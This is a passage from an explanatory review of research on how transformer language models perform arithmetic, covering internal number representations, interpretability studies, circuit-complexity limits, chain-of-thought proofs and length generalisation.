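Each pair gives a position on a circle. The circle for *T* = 10 is like a clock face with ten hours, where 36 and 59 point to 6 and 9. The circle for *T* = 2 shows only whether the number is odd or even. Since *a* itself also grows steadily, the points form a spring-shaped coil, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a helix.

On such circles, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

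| *T* | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |

Using the other circles alongside the one for *T* = 100 makes the method far more tolerant of error. On the *T* = 100 circle, neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so an error of more than 1.8° gives the wrong answer. If the *T* = 10 circle has already shown that the answer ends in 5, the nearest alternatives to 95 are 85 and 105, which are 36° away, so an error of almost 18° does no harm.

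Tolerance for error matters because a network's internal values are never perfectly accurate. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed this by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's internal representations of numbers. The fit was almost perfect, but adding positions on the line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

There is good evidence that the models use the helix. Replacing a number's internal state with an ideal helix calculated from the formula preserved most of that state's effect on the answer. Removing the helix from GPT-J's state did about as much damage as removing the whole state. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers together, and feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum. Later layers turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

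The account doesn't yet establish its central step, which is how the network adds the angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses the formula cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they couldn't find that calculation in the network. The account also fits Llama 3.1 8B, the best of the three models at addition, less well than it fits the other two. Llama may use additional methods.

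GPT-J's mistakes offer a way to test the account. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark trace these errors to the final stage, where the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of ten. When 95 is correct, 85 and 105 therefore also score highly. The scores also tilt towards smaller numbers, which would explain why answers are more often too low. A forgotten carry could also give 85 for 36 + 59, but forgotten carries should happen only when the last digits add up to at least ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such problems were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the rest.

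This weakens Brown and colleagues' argument that missed carries were a sign of real calculation in GPT-3. GPT-J was calculating too, but most of its errors that looked like missed carries had another cause.

### A rough size and a last digit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the same kind of sum in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the company released in October 2024. The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers with 30 million "features", which are easier to interpret than neurons because many stand for one recognisable thing. They could then follow which features activated which others on a given prompt, and test the result by changing those features in the original model.

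For 36 + 59, two calculations run side by side:

- Some features respond to the approximate size of the numbers. One of them is active when the model adds something near 36 to something near 60, and it activates another that stands for a sum near 92.
- Other features respond to the exact last digits. One is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and it activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

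The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The estimate is 3 too low, but this doesn't matter, because the next candidate down, 85, is further away. The estimate uses the whole of both numbers, so it already includes the carry, and no separate step carries a 1.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. People explain addition this way in the text that models learn from, but the features showed a different method. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an immediate answer.

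The feature for 6 and 9 is active in lists of academic references as well as in sums written with a plus sign. The journal *Polymer* published each volume in the year given by the volume number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is strong evidence against the idea that Claude has merely memorised complete sums. It has a small addition table for single digits and can use it in different kinds of text. Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for such reusable parts, although a one-digit table is only one part of a general method of addition.

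It is also compatible with the other accounts. A unit that responds to sums ending in 5 is a narrow rule in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, and it also marks a position on Kantamneni and Tegmark's ten-hour clock. The disagreement is largely about whether to call the whole arrangement an algorithm. For numbers below 100 the label makes little difference, because a set of rules that covers every case gives the same answers as a general method.

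Lindsey and colleagues warn that their tools gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then showed only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also traced an imperfect copy of the network, although their tests on Claude itself give some assurance that it uses the main steps they found.

### Do these mechanisms explain the errors?

Estimating the size of an answer separately from its last digits explains some of the models' errors. A model that works this way should make errors that are small relative to the answer, as Qwen3.5-2B did. GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 also make sense if it gets the last digit right and the size slightly wrong.

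The two calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku would not be enough to add long numbers, though. The estimate can be wrong by almost 5 when two-digit numbers add up to around 100, but it would still have to be within 5 when ten-digit numbers add up to around 10 billion. A model that can add numbers that long must work out the middle digits in some other way.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines this in Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 problems, each with three ten-digit numbers to add. The model writes its answer one digit at a time from the left. To get a digit right, it needs the sum of that column and the carry from the columns to its right, whose digits it hasn't written yet.

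Their smaller example is 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds column adds up to 5, the tens column to 14 and the ones column to 11. To get the carry into the hundreds column, we can divide the tens total by 10 and the ones total by 100, and add the results:

14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51.

The whole-number part, 1, is the carry, so the hundreds digit is 5 + 1 = 6 and the full answer is 651. Wen and colleagues call the number before rounding, here 1.51, the carry potential.

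In Qwen3-4B, they found that the internal state changed smoothly with this number rather than jumping from one whole carry to the next. They propose that the model makes a slightly inaccurate estimate of the carry potential and then, in effect, rounds it down. If the true value is 1.51, even a large error leaves the estimate between 1 and 2, so the carry is still right. But if the true value is 0.99, a small error can push the estimate past 1 and add a carry that shouldn't be there. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the carry would be wrong about 42% of the time at 0.99 and almost never at 1.51.

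This theory predicts that wrong digits will usually be off by one and will occur mostly where the carry potential is close to a whole number. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. They also trained a simple program to read the correct digit from the model's internal state, and it worked even when the model then wrote a wrong digit. So at least some errors occur even though the network has the information it needs.

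The theory fits multiplication less well. When Bolton and colleagues applied it to two-digit multiplications by Qwen3.5-2B, it predicted the errors worse than a constant error rate would have. One reason may be that the carries are much larger. The carry potential always stays below 3 when adding three numbers, but it reaches 17 for 99 × 99. Multiplication also combines many partial products, so a wrong digit could have several sources.

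The circles don't fully explain the odd-even pattern either. A circle with *T* = 2 for the whole product encodes only whether the last digit is odd, which gives no information about the tens digit. The pattern would require a similar circle for the tens digit alone. Qwen could have one because it reads and writes single digits, but nobody has yet shown that such a circle causes the pattern.

The largest gap in this research is how the strongest models do arithmetic. The detailed evidence comes mainly from addition and subtraction, in models that were small or already old when the research appeared. None of these studies traces how Qwen3.5-397B gets 99.3% of four-digit multiplications right. It could have larger tables and better estimates of the same kind, or have learned something closer to the school method.

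### From small numbers to large ones

A model could add any two numbers below 100 correctly without having a general method of addition. It could get the last digit of the sum from a one-digit addition table, which has just 100 entries, and the rest from a rough estimate, which would only have to be good enough to separate, say, 85 from 95. Together these could give the right answer to all 10,000 sums, so a perfect score on that range doesn't show how the same model will do with ten-digit numbers.

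Longer numbers can require much more accuracy. If the columns to the right contain a run of nines, the carry potential may be 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999 when there is no carry, and exactly 1 when there is one. Each extra nine makes the gap ten times smaller. A person who works from the right doesn't have this problem, because the carry passes through one column at a time. But if a model estimates the carry all at once, a long enough run of nines will require more accuracy than the model has. Reducing the internal error, perhaps with a larger network, would allow a longer run but wouldn't remove the limit.

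Ordinary tests would rarely reveal this weakness. When we add two random numbers, each column has a one in ten chance of adding up to nine, so the chance of six such columns in a row is about one in a million. A model could score very well on random ten-digit sums and still fail almost every time a carry has to cross six columns.

In a small experiment reported in *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, Videla gave a Llama model four consecutive numbers and had it write the next. When the last number was 314582706123453, the model only had to change the final digit. But when it was 314582706999999, the model had to carry across six nines to get 314582707000000. Even in the best set of problems with such carries, it was right only 18.75% of the time, and its most common error was to write 314582706999999 again. Copying from the prompt could explain this error, so the experiment doesn't show that a poor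 estimate of the carry caused it. It does show that performance on easy cases is a poor guide to performance on hard ones, even when the whole task is to add 1.

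## What can a transformer compute in principle?

A Llama model that can't carry a 1 across six nines may have learned poor parameters, or the design of the transformer may rule out the calculation whatever the parameters are. Theorists examine the second possibility by treating a transformer as an abstract machine and proving what it could do with ideal parameters. Their proofs apply to every model of the same design, including models nobody has trained yet.

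### A fixed number of steps in a row

An attention head works somewhat like a search. From each token's list of numbers, the head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights. The head then returns the weighted average of the values, in which the tokens whose keys best match the query count most.

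A layer processes all the tokens at the same time, using only the lists the previous layer produced. If one step of a procedure needs the result of another, it usually has to happen in a later layer. A model with 100 layers can do perhaps a few hundred steps in a row, whether the question contains ten tokens or ten thousand. Longer questions and wider layers increase the number of calculations done in parallel, but not the number that can be done in sequence. Adding layers allows more steps in a row, but the limit is fixed once the developer has chosen the number of layers.

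Developers accept this limit because parallel computation makes it practical to train on trillions of tokens. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) suggests that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, and describes this as a possible weakness of scaling.

### Shallow circuits

Theorists make the limit precise by comparing a transformer to a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path through it, which corresponds to the number of steps that must be done one after another.

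TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits of these gates can solve at a fixed depth, however long the input is. The number of gates may grow with the input, but no faster than some fixed power of its length.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers in one forward pass can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit. Because the number of layers is fixed, the combined circuit also has a fixed depth. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the averaging in attention is the part that requires majority gates.

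The theorem assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network, measured in bits, grows only as the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, that logarithm (to base 2) is about 20. Real models use 16 or 32 bits whatever the length, so the assumption is reasonable and even a little generous. Earlier proofs that transformers could compute anything relied on unlimited precision. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network with a fixed number of bits, which rounds after every addition, is weaker than the one in the theorem. On long enough inputs, it can't even tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones.

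These results concern what happens as inputs grow without limit, and Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that a transformer might easily solve small cases of a problem outside TC0. Their negative results are also mainly about exact solutions, so a transformer may still answer correctly on most inputs.

Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Claims that a transformer can't solve a particular problem in P in one pass therefore usually rest on a conjecture that most theorists believe.

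### Shuffling five objects

The standard example of a simple task that probably lies outside TC0 is keeping track of five objects while someone rearranges them. Suppose that five cups stand in a row:

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first two | B A C D E |
| Move the last to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth | E D A C B |
| Reverse the row | B C A D E |

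The task is to name the cup that comes first at the end, which here is B. A child could do this by following the instructions one at a time.

We can do better than following one instruction at a time. The first two instructions together turn A B C D E into E B A C D, so we can replace them with a single rearrangement. We can do the same for every other pair at the same time. A list of 1,024 instructions then shrinks to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to one. But each doubling of the list requires another round, and a circuit of fixed depth can only carry out a fixed number of rounds.

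There is good reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid this. David Barrington proved in 1986 that tracking a sequence of shuffles of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length. If TC0 circuits could track shuffle sequences of any length, they could solve every problem in NC1, which most theorists think is impossible.

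Long inputs alone don't make a task hard in this sense. A circuit can check whether a string has an odd number of ones by counting them all at once, because their order doesn't matter. The result of a shuffle depends on the order of the moves. A circuit can still work it out in a fixed number of counting stages when there are four objects or fewer, but nobody knows how to do this with five.

Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers from scratch. Some learned to write the order after each rearrangement. Others received the same intermediate orders as extra training targets, but couldn't write them down and use them. This second group tested whether written steps help only by giving the model more information to learn from. The transformers that wrote out the steps solved the task. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among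 five possibilities. Shallow transformers did do well without written steps on a task where order doesn't matter, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, as long as the lists were of reasonable length.

For a large language model, however, this limit may matter only on very long lists. If each round of pairing took four layers, a 120-layer model could do thirty rounds, enough for a list of about a billion rearrangements. So TC0 is a poor explanation when a large model loses track of swaps among twenty cups, or of five cups after twenty swaps. The model has enough layers but may not have learned to use them for pairing.

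### Multiplication is inside the limit

Multiplication can be done in parallel, although people working on paper do it one step at a time. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) lists integer multiplication, division and sorting among the problems that TC0 circuits can solve. A circuit can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other at the same time, and majority gates can then add the results in a fixed number of stages.

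Even a carry that crosses many columns doesn't need to move one column at a time. When we add two numbers, a carry enters a column if two conditions hold:

- somewhere to the right, the digits of one column add up to 10 or more
- in every column between the two, the digits add up to exactly 9.

A circuit can check all the columns where a carry could start in parallel. In 314582706999999 + 1, the ones column adds up to 10 and the next five columns each add up to 9, so a carry enters the millions column. Longer runs of nines require gates with more inputs, but no extra depth. A network that worked this way would not need a more accurate estimate of the carry as the runs got longer.

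Li and colleagues also proved a converse to the limit. For any problem in TC0 and any input length, some transformer solves the problem in one pass, with a number of layers that doesn't grow with the length. But longer inputs may require wider layers, and each length may require a different transformer. GPT-5.4 might therefore be too narrow to multiply five-digit numbers immediately, even with better parameters. Still, the proof shows that the TC0 limit doesn't explain the model's near-zero accuracy, so the explanation must lie in its size or in what it learned.

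### Looking up one fact through another

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) identifies a limit that applies at a definite size. The paper considers questions such as "What is the profession of John's mother?", where the prompt lists everyone's mother and then everyone's profession. Answering requires two lookups, and the second depends on the result of the first.

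Suppose the model has only one attention layer. Information about professions has to reach the question before the layer has identified John's mother, so it must include everyone's profession to guarantee a correct answer. If there are *n* people and *n* possible professions, the whole list takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. A layer with *H* heads, each returning *d* numbers of *p* bits, can deliver only about *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. When the list takes more bits than that, the layer must get some questions wrong.

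For example, 100 heads that each return 100 numbers of 16 bits can deliver 161,600 bits, so the proof applies once there are about 12,000 people. With 24,000 people and random lists and questions, the error rate is at least 18%.

The proof covers only a single layer. A model with two layers could avoid the limit by finding the mother in the first layer and her profession in the second. Peng and colleagues suspect that models with many layers have a similar weakness, but their evidence is a set of failed examples. They also argue, from a conjecture about computers with little memory, that transformers of any fixed depth can't do some computations that are crucial for multi-step tasks. They include multi-digit multiplication among these tasks, but TC0 circuits can multiply, so this argument can't explain failures at multiplication.

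### What written steps change

With a chain of thought, a model gets another forward pass for every token it writes. For the cups, it could write "B A C D E", then "E B A C D", and so on, making only one rearrangement at a time.

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a general proof. They number the gates of a circuit so that each gate comes after the ones that feed it. The transformer then writes the output of one gate per token. For each token, attention fetches the gate's input bits, and the feed-forward part applies AND, OR or NOT. A chain of *T* tokens can therefore reproduce any circuit with *T* gates, however deep it is.

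The content of the tokens is essential. Wei and colleagues had found that models did no better than usual when they wrote a row of dots instead of their reasoning. The proof offers an explanation, since dots give the model more forward passes but carry no results from one pass to the next.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the length of the chain, for an input of *n* tokens:

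| Length of the chain | Problems that a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| No written steps | Only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | At most those that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Any task with a fixed set of possible states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the class P |

The proof for the last row has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one square at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the symbol written and the direction moved. Attention finds the machine's current square by adding up the earlier moves, then reads that square by finding the most recent step at which the machine was there. The transformer can therefore solve everything in P. It can't solve more, because an ordinary computer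 can run the transformer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*.

Very short chains also add little, because a shallow circuit can check every possible chain in parallel and pick the consistent one. If each token is one of two symbols, for example, there are only 1,024 possible chains of ten tokens.

The proofs that transformers can do these things use a somewhat idealised design. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, an attention head averages only over the tokens that match best, and the network rescales its numbers in a slightly unusual way. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 result that ordinary softmax attention can also simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

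A transformer that can't solve a problem in one pass may therefore still be able to solve it by writing out intermediate steps. The one-pass limit applies to immediate answers, but not to reasoning models. For a model that can write as much as it needs, the question is how much it must write to solve a given problem.

### How long must the chain be?

For some tasks, the chain of thought must grow at least as fast as the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves this for multiplication, finding the median, deciding whether the number of ones is odd, and deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The minimum number of written steps grows roughly as *N* or *N* log *N*, where *N* is the length of the input. Proving that a task needs many more steps than this would also prove that it is slow on Turing machines, and mathematicians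 have found such proofs extremely difficult for any problem of this kind.

These minimums apply to hard attention, in which a head reads only the best-matching token. Ordinary attention can count the 1s in an input by averaging over all the tokens, so real models may sometimes need fewer steps.

A chain of thought that is proven to exist can also be very long. A Turing machine spends many steps moving along its tape, while a real computer can go directly to any place in its memory. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) shows how a transformer can imitate a machine with this direct access. A step that changes one memory location of *w* bits takes 2*w* + 4 tokens, or 132 tokens on a 64-bit machine. This is much more efficient than simulating a tape, but each such step still needs more than a hundred forward passes, while an ordinary processor does billions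 of these steps each second.

### Computers built from transformers

Some researchers have gone beyond existence proofs and built transformers that run programs. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues designed a looped transformer, which feeds the output of its last layer back into its first instead of writing tokens. Each pass through its ten layers carries out one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less.

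This instruction alone is enough to compute anything a computer can. For example, a program can add 5 to 3 by subtracting 5 from 0 to get −5, and then subtracting −5 from 3 to get 8.

*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) describes an eight-layer transformer that executes 22 kinds of instruction. Turkcan calculated all 4.7 million parameters from hand-designed formulas, without training. The transformer runs programs compiled from a subset of C, including a 284-instruction Sudoku solver.

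*Loom* also shows how a network can compute exact results with inexact numbers. It stores each bit as +1 or −1, and small errors build up as the numbers pass through the layers. The last layer moves any stored value within 0.1 of +1 or −1 back to exactly that value, so errors can't accumulate across instructions. Turkcan tested the subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers, and it was right every time. Qwen3-4B's slightly inaccurate carries therefore result from how that model represents numbers and aren't unavoidable in neural networks.

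*Loom* isn't a language model, since it has no text to continue. In March 2026, Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026) announced a transformer that is closer to one, which can run C programs for millions of steps while producing tokens in the usual way. According to the company's post *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026), the transformer has seven layers and only 36 numbers per token. Its parameters contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which programmers can translate C. For 3 + 5, the input contains instructions to store 3, store 5, add them and output the result. The transformer writes 3, 5 and 8 as it carries these out, using at most five tokens per instruction.

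To run a program, the transformer must find the value it last stored at a given place in memory. Percepta does this with keys of only two numbers. The key for place *j* is (2*j*, −*j*²) and the query for place *i* is (*i*, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding them gives

2*ij* − *j*² = *i*² − (*i* − *j*)²,

which is highest when *j* = *i*. For place 3, the key for 3 scores 9, while those for 2 and 4 score 8. The head then takes only the highest-scoring match, so it doesn't mix in values from neighbouring places.

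Such small keys also make the search fast. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier token, which becomes very slow after a million steps. Percepta treats the keys as points on a plane and keeps track of the outermost ones, where the best match must lie, so the time for each search grows only as the logarithm of the number of tokens. The system writes more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes, enough time to write about five million tokens at that speed.

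### Did Percepta train its interpreter?

The post is unclear about whether Percepta's transformer learned its interpreter from examples, which would substantially change what the result means. Tzamos writes that the model "learns an interpreter", but also refers to "compilation machinery" that generated the weights. A comparison table on the project page for *Loom* lists the weights as constructed or trained, without specifying which.

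Percepta's code makes it fairly clear that the weights were constructed rather than learned through training. The company describes the program it released as a way to "compile programs directly into transformer weights". An independent developer translating it in a project called *mlx-transformer-vm* lists "analytical weight construction" among the parts still to copy. So Percepta's programmers worked out how the interpreter should operate, and software converted their design into parameters. The perfect execution shows that a transformer can hold an exact procedure and follow it for millions of steps, but it is no evidence that training would produce such a transformer.

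Developers have since put similar machinery into ordinary language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) describes two projects, QwenPU and Qwenputer, that compile a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. Such a processor is inside the model's parameters, but the model still has to give it the right problem, as it would with an external calculator.

### From possible to learned

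The theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but training still has to find them, and for some simple rules it gets almost no signal about where they are.

Suppose a model sees random strings of 100 bits, and the correct answer is 1 if the number of ones in three particular positions is odd and 0 otherwise. Nobody tells the model which positions matter. Even if it identifies two of the three, its answers are right only half the time, no better than random guessing, because the remaining bit is as likely to reverse the answer as not.

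*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that training on tasks like this takes very many adjustments if the examples show only the final answers. If the examples also include the correct intermediate results, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single adjustment. Each intermediate result depends on only two earlier bits, so the model gets useful feedback on every step.

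*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) covers the simpler task in which every bit counts. It gives a good guarantee of learning with written steps and a much worse one without them. This is consistent with Kim and Suzuki's result, although a worse guarantee doesn't prove that learning is harder. In Kim and Suzuki's fastest case, though, the training examples included the correct steps, written by someone who already knew the procedure.

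## Does training find the general rule or only familiar cases?

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on nearly every small multiplication, then gave it larger ones to test whether it had learned a general rule. They concluded that it had learned to match familiar pieces of calculation rather than to multiply.

### The 2023 experiment

Dziri and colleagues described each calculation as a graph in which every intermediate value is a point, with arrows leading to it from the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, 7 and 9 lead to 63, which gives a final digit of 3 and a carry of 6. Then 7 and 4 lead to 28, the carry makes it 34, and joining 34 and 3 gives 343. The longest chain of arrows shows how many steps have to happen one after another, so researchers can use it to compare how hard different problems are.

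Without special training, ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering every combination of sizes up to a limit set by cost. That limit included three-digit by three-digit problems but not four-digit by three-digit ones. GPT-3 solved nearly all the test problems of the sizes it had trained on, including ones held out of the training data, so it hadn't simply memorised answers. But its accuracy collapsed on larger problems.

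A second version of GPT-3, trained on examples that showed every step of long multiplication, also failed on larger problems. The researchers kept training both versions long after their scores had levelled off, at a cost of about $90,000, to see whether either would suddenly switch to the general rule. Gwern had thought a model might, but neither version did.

To explain the results, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the pieces of each test calculation had appeared in the training data. A piece is an intermediate value together with everything that leads to it, such as the 34 in 7 × 49. Pieces of the problems the model solved had appeared significantly more often than pieces of those it failed. Some correct answers also didn't follow from the written steps. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which this test's training data didn't include, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at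 least one mistake in the working. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because the researchers couldn't look inside GPT-3 to see how it used the familiar pieces.

Dziri and colleagues also argued that transformers may be inherently limited on such tasks, and that telling a model to write out its steps can't solve the problem. As a prediction about accuracy, this was wrong. Most large models now solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications immediately, and the best reasoning models multiply 20-digit numbers correctly.

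But tests of newer models haven't repeated the experiment, because Dziri and colleagues knew exactly which sizes of multiplication GPT-3 had been trained on, whereas outsiders don't know this for commercial models. The experiment still shows, more narrowly, that GPT-3 was trained on many small multiplications, with and without written steps, and did not learn a rule that worked on larger ones.

### The digits in the middle

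Training on answers can fail even when the test problems are no longer than the training problems. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a small two-layer transformer from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit multiplications. The model wrote the ones digit of each answer first. It got about 81% of the digits right but less than 1% of the entire answers. A 12-layer model did no better.

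The model quickly learned the leftmost digit of the answer and the two rightmost, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. Dziri and colleagues had noticed a related pattern in GPT-3, which often got the first and last digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their first digits, so a model can get both without doing the whole calculation.

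A middle digit needs much more information. For 347 × 28, we can work out each digit from a running sum, which is the sum of the products that belong in that column plus the carry from the column to its right:

| Column | Products of digits | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| Tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 2 = 46 | 5 | 51 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 × 8 + 4 × 2 = 32 | 5 | 37 | 7 |
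| Thousands | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

When a model multiplies two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right of the answer depends on ten products of digits, and the fifth depends on thirteen. Bai and colleagues call this a long-range dependency, because the model has to combine information from tokens that are far apart. A model that combines only some of the products probably guesses a middle digit only slightly better, so training may give it hardly any useful feedback, as in Kim and Suzuki's task with the three hidden positions.

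The same small network can learn to multiply if it is trained differently. Bai and colleagues first trained a second copy on examples that included the written steps of long multiplication. After each pass through the data, they removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the question and answer remained. This method, called implicit chain of thought, made the model do more and more of the calculation internally. By the end, it solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

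The first layer of this model multiplies pairs of digits and stores the results at different tokens. The second layer collects the products needed for the next digit. Bai and colleagues could read a good estimate of the running sum from this model's internal state, but a much worse one from the model trained only on answers.

This suggested a simpler remedy. The researchers went back to training without written steps, but added a second term to the loss:

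total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of (estimated running sum − true running sum)².

A simple formula computes the estimate from the output of two attention heads, and λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this change, the two-layer model got 99% of the answers right.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can fail to learn a method its network can carry out. It is weaker evidence about very large models, because Bai and colleagues tested networks of only 2 and 12 layers. They also cite a model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% accuracy. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B gets nearly all four-digit multiplications right immediately, although its training may have included many written solutions. *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago news article about the research, goes beyond this evidence when it says that a model trained in the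 standard way stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales".

Both remedies also require training data containing either the steps or the running sums. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the extra term suits only this task, and hope others will find a more general solution.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the long-range dependency in multiplication comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei instead put the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid. Values then move diagonally towards one column, where carries pass from each cell to the next, so every change depends only on neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits and made no mistakes in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 bits, or about 1,200 decimal digits.

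Much of the multiplication was already done, though, because the grid contained all the partial products from the start. The training data also gave the correct next state of the grid at each step. A small transformer with the same grid and data learned to predict single steps perfectly, but failed completely when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

### Numbers longer than those in training

Length generalisation is applying a rule correctly to inputs longer than those in training. Researchers test for it to see whether a model has learned a general rule or a shortcut that works only at familiar lengths. According to the review *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), models trained to add numbers of up to a certain length fail badly when the numbers are even one digit longer. The review attributes this failure to the position encoding, which is the information a transformer receives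 about where each token is.

An absolute position encoding has a separate set of numbers for each position, so a network trained on at most 16 tokens never learns to use position 17. A relative encoding makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, which can be the same in a short text and a long one. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares the two on a simple task, repeating the token from three places earlier. After training on at most 16 tokens, a small transformer with a relative encoding was still 100% accurate at 48 tokens. One with an absolute encoding fell to 37%, slightly more than the one-third of the positions it had seen in training.

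Addition is harder than copying because the distance between matching digits changes with the length of the numbers. If each digit is a token, the two hundreds digits in 347+285 are four tokens apart. In a sum of two ten-digit numbers, matching digits are eleven tokens apart. A model that has learned to look back four tokens will combine the wrong digits in the longer sum.

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), researchers gave each digit a code for its place within its own number. If both numbers are written ones digit first, digits in the same column have the same code, however long the numbers are. Training on short numbers would normally leave the codes for high places untrained, so the researchers started the count at a random point in each example. A 20-digit number might use codes 1 to 20 in one example and 61 to 80 in another. After training on numbers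 of up to 20 digits, the models added numbers of up to 100 digits with about 99% accuracy, according to *Arbitrary-Length Generalization for Addition in a Tiny Transformer* (2024). Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo apply a similar idea to other tasks in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026). They choose position values at random during training so that longer texts don't bring unfamiliar values.

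With an earlier method, models had to train on numbers of up to 40 digits to add 100-digit numbers. Researchers used this method to train several copies of the same model, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the examples. Some copies were almost perfect on 100-digit sums, while others got no 90-digit sums right. Whether training finds the general rule can therefore depend on chance as well as on the model's design and data.

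Nobody yet has a method that gets training to find the general rule across tasks. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the results of training small transformers and testing large language models. They found that different tasks need different position encodings and that current theories don't explain why. The theories were much better at predicting failure than success. A task often counts as easy in theory because someone has designed parameters by hand that solve it, but training may never find them. For instance, TC0 circuits can compute whether a string has an odd number of ones, but the small transformers couldn't learn this even on their training examples.

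*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) gives a quantity that researchers can calculate before training, and proves that if it equals 1, the rule will carry over exactly to longer inputs. The theory covers only a single attention head. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) finds that a few long training examples can be worth more than many short ones. It doesn't yet take position encodings into account, but it cites evidence that RoPE, a widely used relative encoding, may make length generalisation worse. RoPE worked perfectly in the copying experiment, however, which again suggests that the best encoding depends on the task.

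### Which written steps help

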